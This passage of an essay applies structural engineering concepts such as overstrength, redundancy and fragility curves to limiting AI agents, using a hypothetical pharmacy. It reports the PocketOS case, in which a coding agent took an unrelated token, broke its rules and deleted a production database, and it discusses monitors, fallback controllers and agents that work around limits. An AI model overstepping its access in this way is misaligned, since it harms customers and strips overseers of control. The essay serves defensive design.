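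The strong links have to work at the agent's top speed rather than its average. On an ordinary day 1,700 renewals go out without a pharmacist's review, between three and four a minute. Suppose the agent could approve 20 a minute if nothing slowed it down. If a manager took half an hour to notice a problem and stop the agent, about 100 renewals would go out at the average speed but 600 at top speed, which is more than the staff can reverse in a day. A log that can record four entries a minute but drops some at 20 would be missing entries from the period investigators needed to examine.

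Spending limits protect other parts of the service too. If the pharmacy pays for the agent and the interaction database from one prepaid account, an agent stuck in a loop could use up the money and cut off the database. The spending limit has to stop the agent while the account still has enough to keep the database running.

Limits can have overstrength as well. If the counter updates every five minutes, an agent at top speed can send another 100 renewals before the counter stops it. A counter set at 500 would then stop the agent at 600, an overstrength factor of 1.2. To stop it at 500, the owner has to set the counter at 400.

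The factor ω corresponds more loosely to the way an incident also changes the load on the staff. If calls from worried patients take up a fifth of their time, they can reverse only 400 renewals that day, so the owner should set the counter at 300.

At that setting, the agent pauses five or six times a day. The pharmacists have time for about 100 reviews on top of the 300 cases the checker refers to them, so they can examine 17 approvals at each pause. Checking these takes the four of them about 20 minutes, a delay that should harm nobody. If half the approvals are wrong, they are almost certain to find a bad one. If a tenth are wrong, they will miss the problem at about one pause in six. Another batch will then go out, and the staff will need a second day to recall everything.

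A limit like this will sometimes trip for harmless reasons, such as a rush of requests after a rival closes. Managers may then raise it and forget to lower it again. A limit set too high is like the beam with too much steel, because it can allow more renewals than the staff can reverse. If managers raise the limit to 1,000, the staff must be able to reverse at least 1,000 renewals. A sensible rule would let managers raise the limit only after showing that the staff can handle the larger number.

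Engineers have tested enough beams to give a typical range for their overstrength, and a beam might turn out 60% stronger than calculated. Permissions have no such range, and a credential that its owner thinks allows one action may allow hundreds.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The AI Incident Database dates the loss of the company's live database to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while the data was still missing. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a separate test environment when it ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send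 Railway, the company that hosted the database, a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's system required no confirmation. Crane wrote that Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

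Abdelwahab gave Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirmed that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane had complained that every Railway token was this powerful. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

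Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The agent instead used an older route through the API (the interface programs use to send commands), which deleted volumes immediately. The command also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. But Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site and recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that it was apparently complete.

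The token should have given way first. If it had allowed only changes to domains, Railway would have refused the command and the agent's task would have failed without harming the rental companies. Instead, the token had enormous overstrength. The 48-hour undo was a sound strong link on the dashboard, but it didn't exist on the route the agent took. The backups PocketOS relied on didn't protect against losing the volume, because the same command affected both.

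The offsite copy was the strong link, and it saved the data. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS needed a promised recovery time as well as a surviving copy, because its customers had to hand over cars in the meantime.

Nobody could have stopped the agent by hand in nine seconds. At that speed, the owner has to rely on a system that blocks the action beforehand or lets them undo it afterwards. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and delayed the deletion of backups. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. It might be too short if an agent deleted something on a Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday.

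### The Swedish television edit

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported what sounded like a similar loss. According to the newspaper's sources, as relayed in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a production company had given an AI agent access to its server, and a month before the premiere of the reality show *The Challenge*, the agent had erased the finished edit of the entire season, which had taken hundreds of days of work.

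But Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster, TV4, said that no AI agent had acted independently and that the big problem was a backup that hadn't worked (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The case is therefore not evidence of how AI agents behave.

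The deletion is still a useful example of capacity design, whoever or whatever caused it. The backup was the strong link, and it failed. A trial restoration might have exposed the problem beforehand. The permission to delete should have been the weak link. Someone editing a season doesn't need to be able to erase the only finished copy in one step, and blocking the deletion would have delayed them by a few minutes. The producers could recut the show from the surviving raw footage, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027.

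### Limits outside the agent

PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent, and Cursor's instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had run one anyway, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

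Crane's main conclusion, which doesn't depend on the confession, is that instructions to a model are advisory, so enforcement has to come from the systems that issue tokens, receive commands and carry out deletions. Written instructions may well prevent many mistakes, but nobody can say under what conditions they will stop working, so a designer can't use them to decide how strong the backups must be.

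Microsoft has proposed rules that would protect some of the strong links by governing how the model itself behaves. Its draft code of conduct, published in September, would bar the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code is due to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

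A developer could also train a model to let a task fail rather than work around a limit. The task would then give way before the limits do. An agent that behaved this way at PocketOS would have reported the credential problem and stopped. But this works only if the model behaves as trained, and some agents do work around limits, so the pharmacy would still need its counter.

Software often gives an agent a way around limits outside it, whereas the sideways force on a floor has to pass through the building to reach the ground. At PocketOS, the agent avoided the dashboard's 48-hour delay by sending its command another way. It didn't use Railway's newer connection for AI tools. Abdelwahab writes that this connection offers only predefined actions, so an agent can't go rogue through it. That may be true, but any powerful token left in a file would let another agent bypass the connection too.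 At the pharmacy, the counter would be useless if the agent could also email orders to the dispensary. The designer has to find every route to a harmful action and put the limit where all the routes meet.

### A simple controller that takes over

Something has to run the service after a limit trips. In a *two-channel architecture*, a complex controller does the normal work under a monitor. If the monitor detects a safety risk, it switches control to a second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. The Simplex architecture is a well-known version of this design. The simple controller usually does the job less well, but engineers can predict its behavior.

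The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still succeed. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, discuss this kind of condition for an emergency braking system that overrides a car's driver. They write it as

EB(S) ⊆ S

where S is the set of situations known to be safe, and EB(S) is the set of situations that emergency braking can lead to from them. Braking that starts anywhere in S must leave the car in S.

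Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to brake to a stop. If its automatic system takes half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres before braking, so it needs 35 metres in total. With a person who took a second and a half to react, it would need 55 metres. If an obstacle is 40 metres away, only the automatic system can stop the car in time. Rueß and Burton argue that handing control back to a human is often impossible for this reason.

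In their example, the braking system also relies on machine learning to perceive the road. Even perfectly verified brakes won't help if the system fails to detect a cyclist. The simple channel should therefore depend on the complex one as little as possible.

At the pharmacy, the simple channel could be the software that grants seven-day extensions, which already works without the agent. It would need three facts about each request: whether the patient is on the approved low-risk list, whether the medicine is urgent, and whether this request has already had an extension. These give only eight combinations, so a pharmacist can check what the software does in every one. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check this way.

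This arrangement fails when no simple action is safe. For example, if a doctor may have stopped a patient's blood thinner, automatically extending the prescription could cause bleeding, but refusing to extend it could let a clot form. The software can only send the case to a pharmacist, which protects the patient if one is available in time. A surgical robot has a similar problem if it has to stop halfway through an operation.

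For such cases, the designer has to limit when the complex controller may start. The pharmacy could let its agent decide blood-thinner renewals only while enough pharmacists are on duty to take over all the renewals at once. At night, those requests would go straight to a pharmacist on call.

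## Redundancy and failures with a common cause

The simple controller, the offsite backup and the pharmacist on call protect patients only if they still work after the agent fails. A system has *redundancy* when it has more than one way to carry a load or perform a function.

*Spare copies* duplicate a part exactly. If the pharmacy runs its agent on two servers, one can take over when the other's power supply burns out. But if the agent misreads weekly doses as daily ones, both copies will. *Different designs* do the same job in different ways, as when the agent and the checking model come from different companies. Each can catch the other's design faults unless both have the same ones. An *alternative load path* carries the load by another route. When a building loses a column, for example, the beams above may hang from their neighbours, although nobody installed them as spare columns. Similarly,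 the pharmacy's seven-day extension gets the patient the medicine without deciding the renewal.

Any of these can suffer a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail together because they share a weakness or a trigger. The San Francisco blackout was such a trigger for Waymo's cars.

### The seismic penalty for too few parts

The American standard multiplies the earthquake forces a building must be designed to resist by a *redundancy factor*, ρ, of either 1.0 or 1.3. The code consultants S. K. Ghosh Associates (2014) trace this factor to the 1994 Northridge earthquake, in which steel frames fractured but stayed standing. Engineers who studied the damage concluded that pressure to save money had led many designers to rely on very few parts to resist sideways force.

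Buildings in the less demanding seismic categories use a redundancy factor of 1.0. In the higher categories, as STRUCTURE magazine (2021) explains, designers must generally use 1.3 unless the building passes one of two tests. One test resembles the notional removal that British engineers use. The engineer recalculates a storey's strength with a single brace removed. According to ideCAD's *Redundancy Factor ASCE 7-16 Section 12.3.4*, a help page for structural software, the storey may lose at most 33% of its strength, and the building must not become prone to extreme twisting. For a frame without braces, the engineer instead assumes that the joints at both ends of one beam no longer resist bending.

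Suppose a storey must resist 500 kips. With four equal braces, losing one removes 25% of the strength and leaves 375 kips. If the building doesn't twist too much, ρ is 1.0. With two braces, losing one removes half the strength, so ρ is 1.3 and the designer must provide 650 kips. If one of those braces then fails, 325 kips remain, less than in the four-brace storey, even though the two-brace storey started out 30% stronger. The penalty doesn't fully make up for the missing braces, but it gives the owner a financial reason to include them.

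The test counts parts but does not check whether they share a weakness, so four braces with the same defective weld pass it just as four sound ones would.

### The arithmetic of three checks

Suppose three checks examine every renewal at the pharmacy, and each misses 5% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, a bad renewal gets past all three with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. If the agent makes 20 bad renewals a day, one gets through about every 400 days.

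This multiplication is valid only if a miss by one check makes a miss by the others no more likely. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers developed the *beta-factor model* for equipment that doesn't meet this condition. The model assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from a shared cause that defeats every part at once, while the rest occur independently. If each of n checks misses a fraction Q of bad renewals, then

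P(all miss) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

With β = 0.3 and Q = 0.05, the probability that all three checks fail is 0.015 + 0.035³, or about 1.5%. That is about 120 times the probability if the checks were independent, and a bad renewal now gets through every three or four days.

Nearly all of the 1.5% comes from the shared cause, so a fourth check of the same kind would barely change it, while halving β would halve it. Even a β of 1% makes a triple miss five times as likely as with independent checks.

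To estimate β, the pharmacy could plant known errors in test cases. Suppose it plants 10,000, each check misses 500, and all three miss the same 150. Then β is about 150/500, or 0.3. If the checks failed independently, all three would miss only one or two of the same errors.

A smaller test gives a much less precise estimate. With 200 planted errors, each check would miss about 10, with perhaps 3 of them missed by all the checks. That also gives 0.3, but the true fraction could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The test also covers only errors that somebody thought to plant, and the checks may share blind spots that nobody has imagined. The fraction can change whenever a supplier updates a model. The beta-factor model is also crude, because a real shared cause may make two checks fail but not the third.

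Showing that the checks are independent would be harder still. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the pharmacy would need to see about 24,000 bad renewals without a triple miss to be 95% confident that the rate of triple misses was below 1 in 8,000. At 20 a day, that would take more than three years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software on which lives depend. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it aren't strong enough to replace experiments.

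### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that programmers working separately would make different mistakes. In *N-version programming*, N people or teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority decides the output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of this hope.

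Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

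The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program failed on 323 inputs, and on each of those a program from the other university failed too.

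Some parts of the problem were easier to get wrong than others. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student allowed for only one of these values. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

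Voting would still have helped. A single program failed about 700 times on average in the million tests. The published counts imply that two or more of three randomly chosen programs would fail on the same test about 37 times on average, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about once, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

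For decades the main obstacle to N-version programming was that N programs cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, now that language models write programs cheaply. But 27 programs written by one model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

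Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For pairs of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

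When two models on Helm both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. One pair of models on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

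Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. More accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues found the same trend in separate work, also from 2025. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the trend gives no reason to expect that better models will fail more independently.

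The study also tested models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge's ratings of each model against answers known to be correct.

The problem is worse at the pharmacy in one respect, because a renewal decision is either yes or no and two models that are both wrong will always agree. On a multiple-choice question, they might choose different wrong answers, which would reveal an error.

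The 60% figure describes what happens once both models are wrong, so it doesn't estimate β for the pharmacy. The pharmacy needs to know how often the checker is wrong about cases the agent has already got wrong. Suppose the checker errs on 5% of all cases but on 30% of the agent's mistakes. If the agent makes 20 bad decisions a day, the checker misses six of them, rather than the one its overall error rate would suggest. A test on ordinary cases would still rate the checker as 95% accurate, so the pharmacy has to test it on the agent's mistakes.

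### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft's email service, American air traffic, online banking and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Some experts and officials suspected a shared trigger, the rush to install patches for security flaws that AI tools were finding much faster than before. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It also quoted a security company's technology chief, who said that emergency patches were going into core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of tests.

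The evidence for this trigger is uneven. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collected reporting on nine outages and found only the NSA's explicitly linked to work on vulnerabilities. Patches to the programming language PHP disrupted the agency's classified network for three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). But an earlier article, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), said it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw.

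The bank failures are harder to classify. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched patches, but JPMorgan Chase blamed only a software bug. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced its trouble to two sites that flooded its network with data. A contractor was installing a new router at one of them. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, notes that the FAA doesn't attribute all of them directly to its halt on departures.

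The Director of National Intelligence called the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). One professor told ABC that nobody had fully explained the failures. Hanson points out that no federal agency has published an account that examines the outages together. The reports so far show, at most, that many organisations are under a shared pressure to make more changes and test each one less. That pressure would make failures more frequent everywhere, but wouldn't necessarily make them happen at the same time.

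Microsoft's outage is a clearer example of a common cause inside one company. A fix in July had introduced a defect into its gateway servers, which direct traffic to services such as email. The company's load tests missed it, partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. On 12 November, traffic surged while almost 14% of the servers were out of use. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), which quotes The Register's account, each server that failed had its traffic moved to another with the same defect, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and restarted ones were overwhelmed immediately. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, says 450 million people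 were without email. A Microsoft executive said that neither a cyberattack nor AI tools had caused the outage.

The spare servers would have covered for a broken machine. Against a defect they all contained, switching between them spread the failure.

The outages are a reason for the pharmacy not to change every part at once. If the agent's server, the checker's server and the extension software all need the same patch, staff could install it on one, watch it for a day and then patch the others. Waiting leaves a known flaw open to attackers, so the pharmacy shouldn't delay every patch. The Straits Times cites a count of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. If attackers are known to exploit a flaw, the pharmacy could patch it everywhere immediately. It could stagger most other patches, although attackers may start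 using one of those flaws while it waits.

### What another check costs

Each added check also raises false alarms. On an ordinary day the checking model refers 300 cases to the pharmacists, who use their 100 spare reviews to sample approvals. Suppose a new check wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,700 renewals. That adds 85 cases a day and leaves time to sample only 15 approvals. A second new check with the same error rate would add another 81, bringing the total to 466, more than the 400 the pharmacists can review.

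The pharmacy could reduce false alarms by referring a case only when at least two of the three checks flag it. If each check wrongly flags 5% of good renewals, independently of the others, this rule would cut the share of good renewals referred from 14% to less than 1%. But if misses are also independent, the share of bad renewals that get through would rise from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 140. With β at 30%, it would rise only from 1.5% to about 1.9%, because most of the bad renewals that got through would have passed all three checks anyway. False alarms would fall by less if the checks tended to flag the same good renewals.

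Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can even lower a system's overall reliability, because more parts bring more ways to fail. According to Hochstein, services at a disaster recovery site belonging to Workday, which runs personnel software, unexpectedly wrote to the company's live databases on 13 November and made the data inconsistent. Phillips (2026) reported in *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts* that the outage affected some 11,500 businesses. A backup at the pharmacy should have no permission to change live records until somebody deliberately puts it in charge.

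Extra checks can also make people trust a system too much. While its network was down, the NSA said its infrastructure had "multiple layers of redundancy" (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*). The agency said its most critical capabilities still worked, so the layers may have protected those, but they didn't keep the internal network running.

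At the pharmacy, adding a second model to check renewals might make the pharmacist less careful. Suppose one model misses 5% of bad blood-thinner renewals, and a pharmacist who reads every approval misses 5% of those. Together they miss 0.25%. If a second model misses many of the same renewals as the first, the two models together might still miss 3%. If the pharmacist now trusts them and misses 20% of those, 0.6% of bad renewals reach patients, more than twice as many as before.

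### Real diversity at the pharmacy

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would rely as little as possible on the AI itself, because they think nobody can yet understand such systems well enough to rule out faults. They would guard it with simpler components, much like the controller described earlier. They concede that this is difficult when the guard also needs AI to perceive the world. The pharmacy should be an easier case, because most of its information is already in text and numbers.

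The pharmacy could start by listing the things its agent and checker have in common, then add a check that doesn't depend on those things. The following pairings are inferences from the evidence above, not an established standard.

| What the agent and checker share | How both could fail | A check that doesn't share it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training | Both read a weekly dose as a daily one | Software compares the number of tablets with the patient's last order |
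| The agent's summary of the case | The summary leaves out the doctor's warning | A pharmacist reads the original order |
| The interaction database | A new drug is missing, so neither model sees a warning | Software refers any drug absent from the database to a pharmacist |
| The patient's record | Neither model knows that the doctor has stopped the medicine | Staff ask the patient, or the doctor's office, whether the treatment has changed |
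| A cloud company | Both models stop at once | The extension software runs on the pharmacy's own computer |

A patient who takes one tablet a week needs four tablets for four weeks. If the agent and the checker both misread the dose as one tablet a day, they will approve 28. Software that holds any order more than twice the size of the previous one will stop this order without reading the doctor's instructions.

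A crude check can catch more of the remaining failures than another sophisticated one. Three similar models with a β of 30% together miss about 1.5% of bad renewals, and adding a fourth barely changes that figure. Adding instead a simple rule that misses half of all bad renewals, independently of the models, cuts it to 0.75%.

The pharmacy also needs a rule for when its checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software that used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if the programs' results differed. The pharmacy's equivalent would be to send the case to a pharmacist. If no one could review it in time, a patient on the low-risk list would get the seven-day extension.

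People can undo this diversity without noticing. If one employee writes the instructions for both models, the same misunderstanding about weekly doses can end up in both sets, even though the models come from different companies. If the pharmacist sees only the agent's summary, the pharmacist and a model are again judging the same faulty text. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a hazard analysis of a prescription-monitoring system based on machine learning. The analysis found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and organisations used the system. The pharmacy's list should therefore cover staff routines as well as software.

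Some shared causes of failure will remain. If a doctor orders the wrong dose at the start of a treatment and the first pharmacist supplies it, the agent and the checker will probably approve every later renewal, and the tablet count probably won't reveal the error.

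## Testing how much failure a deployment can take

Limits, fallbacks and independent checks should help the pharmacy get through a failure, but the design alone doesn't show how large a failure they can absorb. Earthquake engineers can answer the same question about a new building by shaking a computer model of it harder and harder until it collapses.

### Shaking a model until it collapses

This method is called *incremental dynamic analysis*. Several versions had appeared before *Incremental Dynamic Analysis* (Vamvatsikos and Cornell, 2002) gave them a common vocabulary. An engineer runs a recording of real ground shaking through a model of the building. If the building stands, the engineer scales the recording up and tries again until the building collapses. The engineer then repeats the test with other recordings, because two recordings of equal strength can strain the same building differently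 and give different collapse points.

The collapse points yield a fragility curve. Baker (2015), in *Efficient analytical fragility function fitting using dynamic structural analysis*, gives the usual formula:

P(collapse at strength x) = Φ(ln(x/θ) / β)

Here θ is the median, the strength of shaking with a 50% chance of making the building collapse. β measures how widely the collapse points spread, and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. To estimate θ and β, the engineer takes the logarithm of each collapse point. The average of the logarithms is ln θ, and their standard deviation is β.

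Suppose five recordings make a building collapse at 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.2 g. Then θ is about 2.0 g and β is about 0.38. The curve gives a 6% chance of collapse at 1.1 g, although none of the five recordings caused a collapse at that level. This estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the data.

The owner would learn much less from a pass-or-fail test at 1.1 g. This building would pass with all five recordings, but so would a building that every recording would bring down between 1.1 and 1.2 g. The Applied Technology Council's *Project Overview* describes a measure that distinguishes the two buildings. This measure, the *collapse margin ratio*, is the median collapse strength divided by the strongest shaking covered by the code. If that shaking is 1.1 g, the first building has a ratio of about 1.8 and the second has a ratio barely above 1.

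Similar analysis can also expose weaknesses in building codes themselves. FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High Seismic Regions* reports that the risk of collapse rose in every type of building analysed for the most dangerous regions. Stronger shaking makes a building move further, but designers can't keep increasing how far it can move before collapsing.

Baker doubts that multiplying a recording of moderate shaking by a large number realistically represents extreme shaking. In *multiple stripes analysis*, engineers instead choose a separate set of recordings for each strength of shaking and count how many cause collapse. Baker found that this gives a more accurate curve for the same number of runs, provided the engineer knows roughly where the building will fail. Neither method can reveal a weakness that the model leaves out. Physical tests can mislead too. The kind of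 welded joint that cracked at Northridge had passed laboratory tests.

### Injecting faults into AI agents

The counterpart for AI is *fault injection*, in which testers break something on purpose and record what happens. They can put software between an agent and its tools, then use it to corrupt a growing share of the tools' results. They can also corrupt the model's outputs or the messages between agents, lengthen delays, or remove parts of the deployment. At each step, they would record which performance levels the deployment had lost.

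Researchers published many such experiments in 2026, but few increased the level of faults in steps. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), for example, compared agents at only two levels, 0 and 0.2.

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, came closer to a full curve. They raised the chance of a fault at each step of a task from 0 to 0.5 in increments of 0.1, and compared five ways of handling errors over 9,000 runs. A fixed sequence of steps with no means of recovery succeeded in 80% of runs at the four lower levels and 49% at the two higher ones. It was brittle in structural terms, because any injected fault ended the task. The success rate fell from 98% to 87% with simple retrying, and only from 99.6% to 97.3% with a system that diagnosed each fault and chose a matching remedy.

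These 9,000 runs simulated the model's behaviour, so they test the error handling more than the agent. In a smaller trial with a live model, all three methods completed every task, so the trial does not show where they would fail.

Success rates can also hide harm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studied ambiguous failures, in which an action may have worked even though the tool reported a problem. When activating a customer's account, agents that retried without checking succeeded in 92%, 84% and 64% of runs at low, medium and high fault rates, and repeated an action that had already worked in 20%, 44% and 72% of runs. When recording an invoice at the high fault rate, they succeeded in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%. A pharmacy that counted only completed renewals would miss patients who had received the same medicine twice.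 Agents that checked, before retrying, whether the first attempt had worked succeeded in every run of both tasks at the high fault rate, but still duplicated an action in 20% of runs.

Testers have to choose how much failure to introduce, because records of ordinary runs can be misleading about how much harm failures do. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), agents succeeded in 40% of runs without errors and in 7% of runs where at least two-fifths of the text came from failed actions and error messages. Hard tasks cause both more errors and more failed runs, so these figures don't show how much of the drop the errors caused.

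### Loud and quiet faults

The kind of fault can matter more than the number of faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models and injected one fault into each, except in a set of clean runs. Some faults produced an error message, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Others silently changed a result, for instance shifting a number by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of the trials with an error message but only 59% of those with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of the comparison cases, where the tool had worked.

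Telling models to check every result made no measurable difference, though only one pair of models received that instruction. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults about 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. Newer models have overtaken some that Kraishan tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the exact rates may have changed.

Remedies that work when a tool reports an error may do nothing when it returns a wrong answer without one. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents against 12 types of fault. For the weakest agent, retrying raised success on some timeout faults from 30% to 100%. When the tool returned out-of-date information, that agent succeeded only three or four times in ten, whatever remedy was tried. Retrying doesn't help if the tool returns the same out-of-date information again.

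A stronger model is not a dependable remedy either. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave corrupted results to two Anthropic models working on mathematics. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for Haiku and to 81% for Sonnet, the more capable model, though each result comes from fewer than 30 corrupted trials. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compared ten frontier models on the same tasks with and without a disturbance. Disturbances lowered their scores by an average of 22% on one set of tasks and 26% on another. Two models scored the same on undisturbed tasks, but disturbances lowered one's score almost three times as much as the other's.

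In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) sorted 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect tools to AI agents, then injected faults in the proportions people had reported. The agents still finished about 93% of their runs, but their average task-completion score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its score than one with 20 billion.

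This is the closest equivalent here to the engineers' library of earthquake recordings. Iannillo and colleagues caution that people are more likely to report lasting faults, so the mix of faults is a stress test. The threads show how common each kind of fault is relative to the others, but not how often a deployment will meet one, so they can't supply the missing hazard curve.

How a deployment's agents are arranged can matter more than which model they use. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between cooperating agents across more than 29,000 runs. Under these faults, a flat arrangement had a 53% success rate, while a chain and a hierarchy each had about 3%. The flat arrangement often gave later agents another way to get the evidence they needed. Switching to it rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, whereas switching models rescued less than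 5%.

### A fragility curve for the pharmacy

The pharmacy could run similar trials in a copy of its service, using old requests so that no patient is at risk. Each trial day would replay 2,000 requests. Simple software would stand in for the four pharmacists and decide at most 400 cases. The testers would corrupt a share of the interaction database's answers and run 20 trial days at each level of corruption.

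The data below are invented. They compare unreadable answers, which send a case to a pharmacist, with plausible answers that omit a warning. An alarm stops automatic approval if the database gives far fewer warnings than usual.

| Share of answers affected | Unreadable: days (of 20) without basic service | Plausible but wrong: days without basic service | Plausible but wrong: days with a dangerous approval |
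|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 10% | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 2 | 16 |
| 50% | 20 | 17 | 5 |

A small increase in unreadable answers is enough to create a backlog. The checker already refers 300 cases a day, and at 5% the unreadable answers add 85 more, which nearly fills the pharmacists' day. At 10% they add 170, and some requests always wait until the next day. The holding state still works even at 50%, because the pharmacists take urgent cases first and reach all of them. A pass-or-fail test at 2% would not have shown when the backlog starts or that urgent cases are still reached at 50%.

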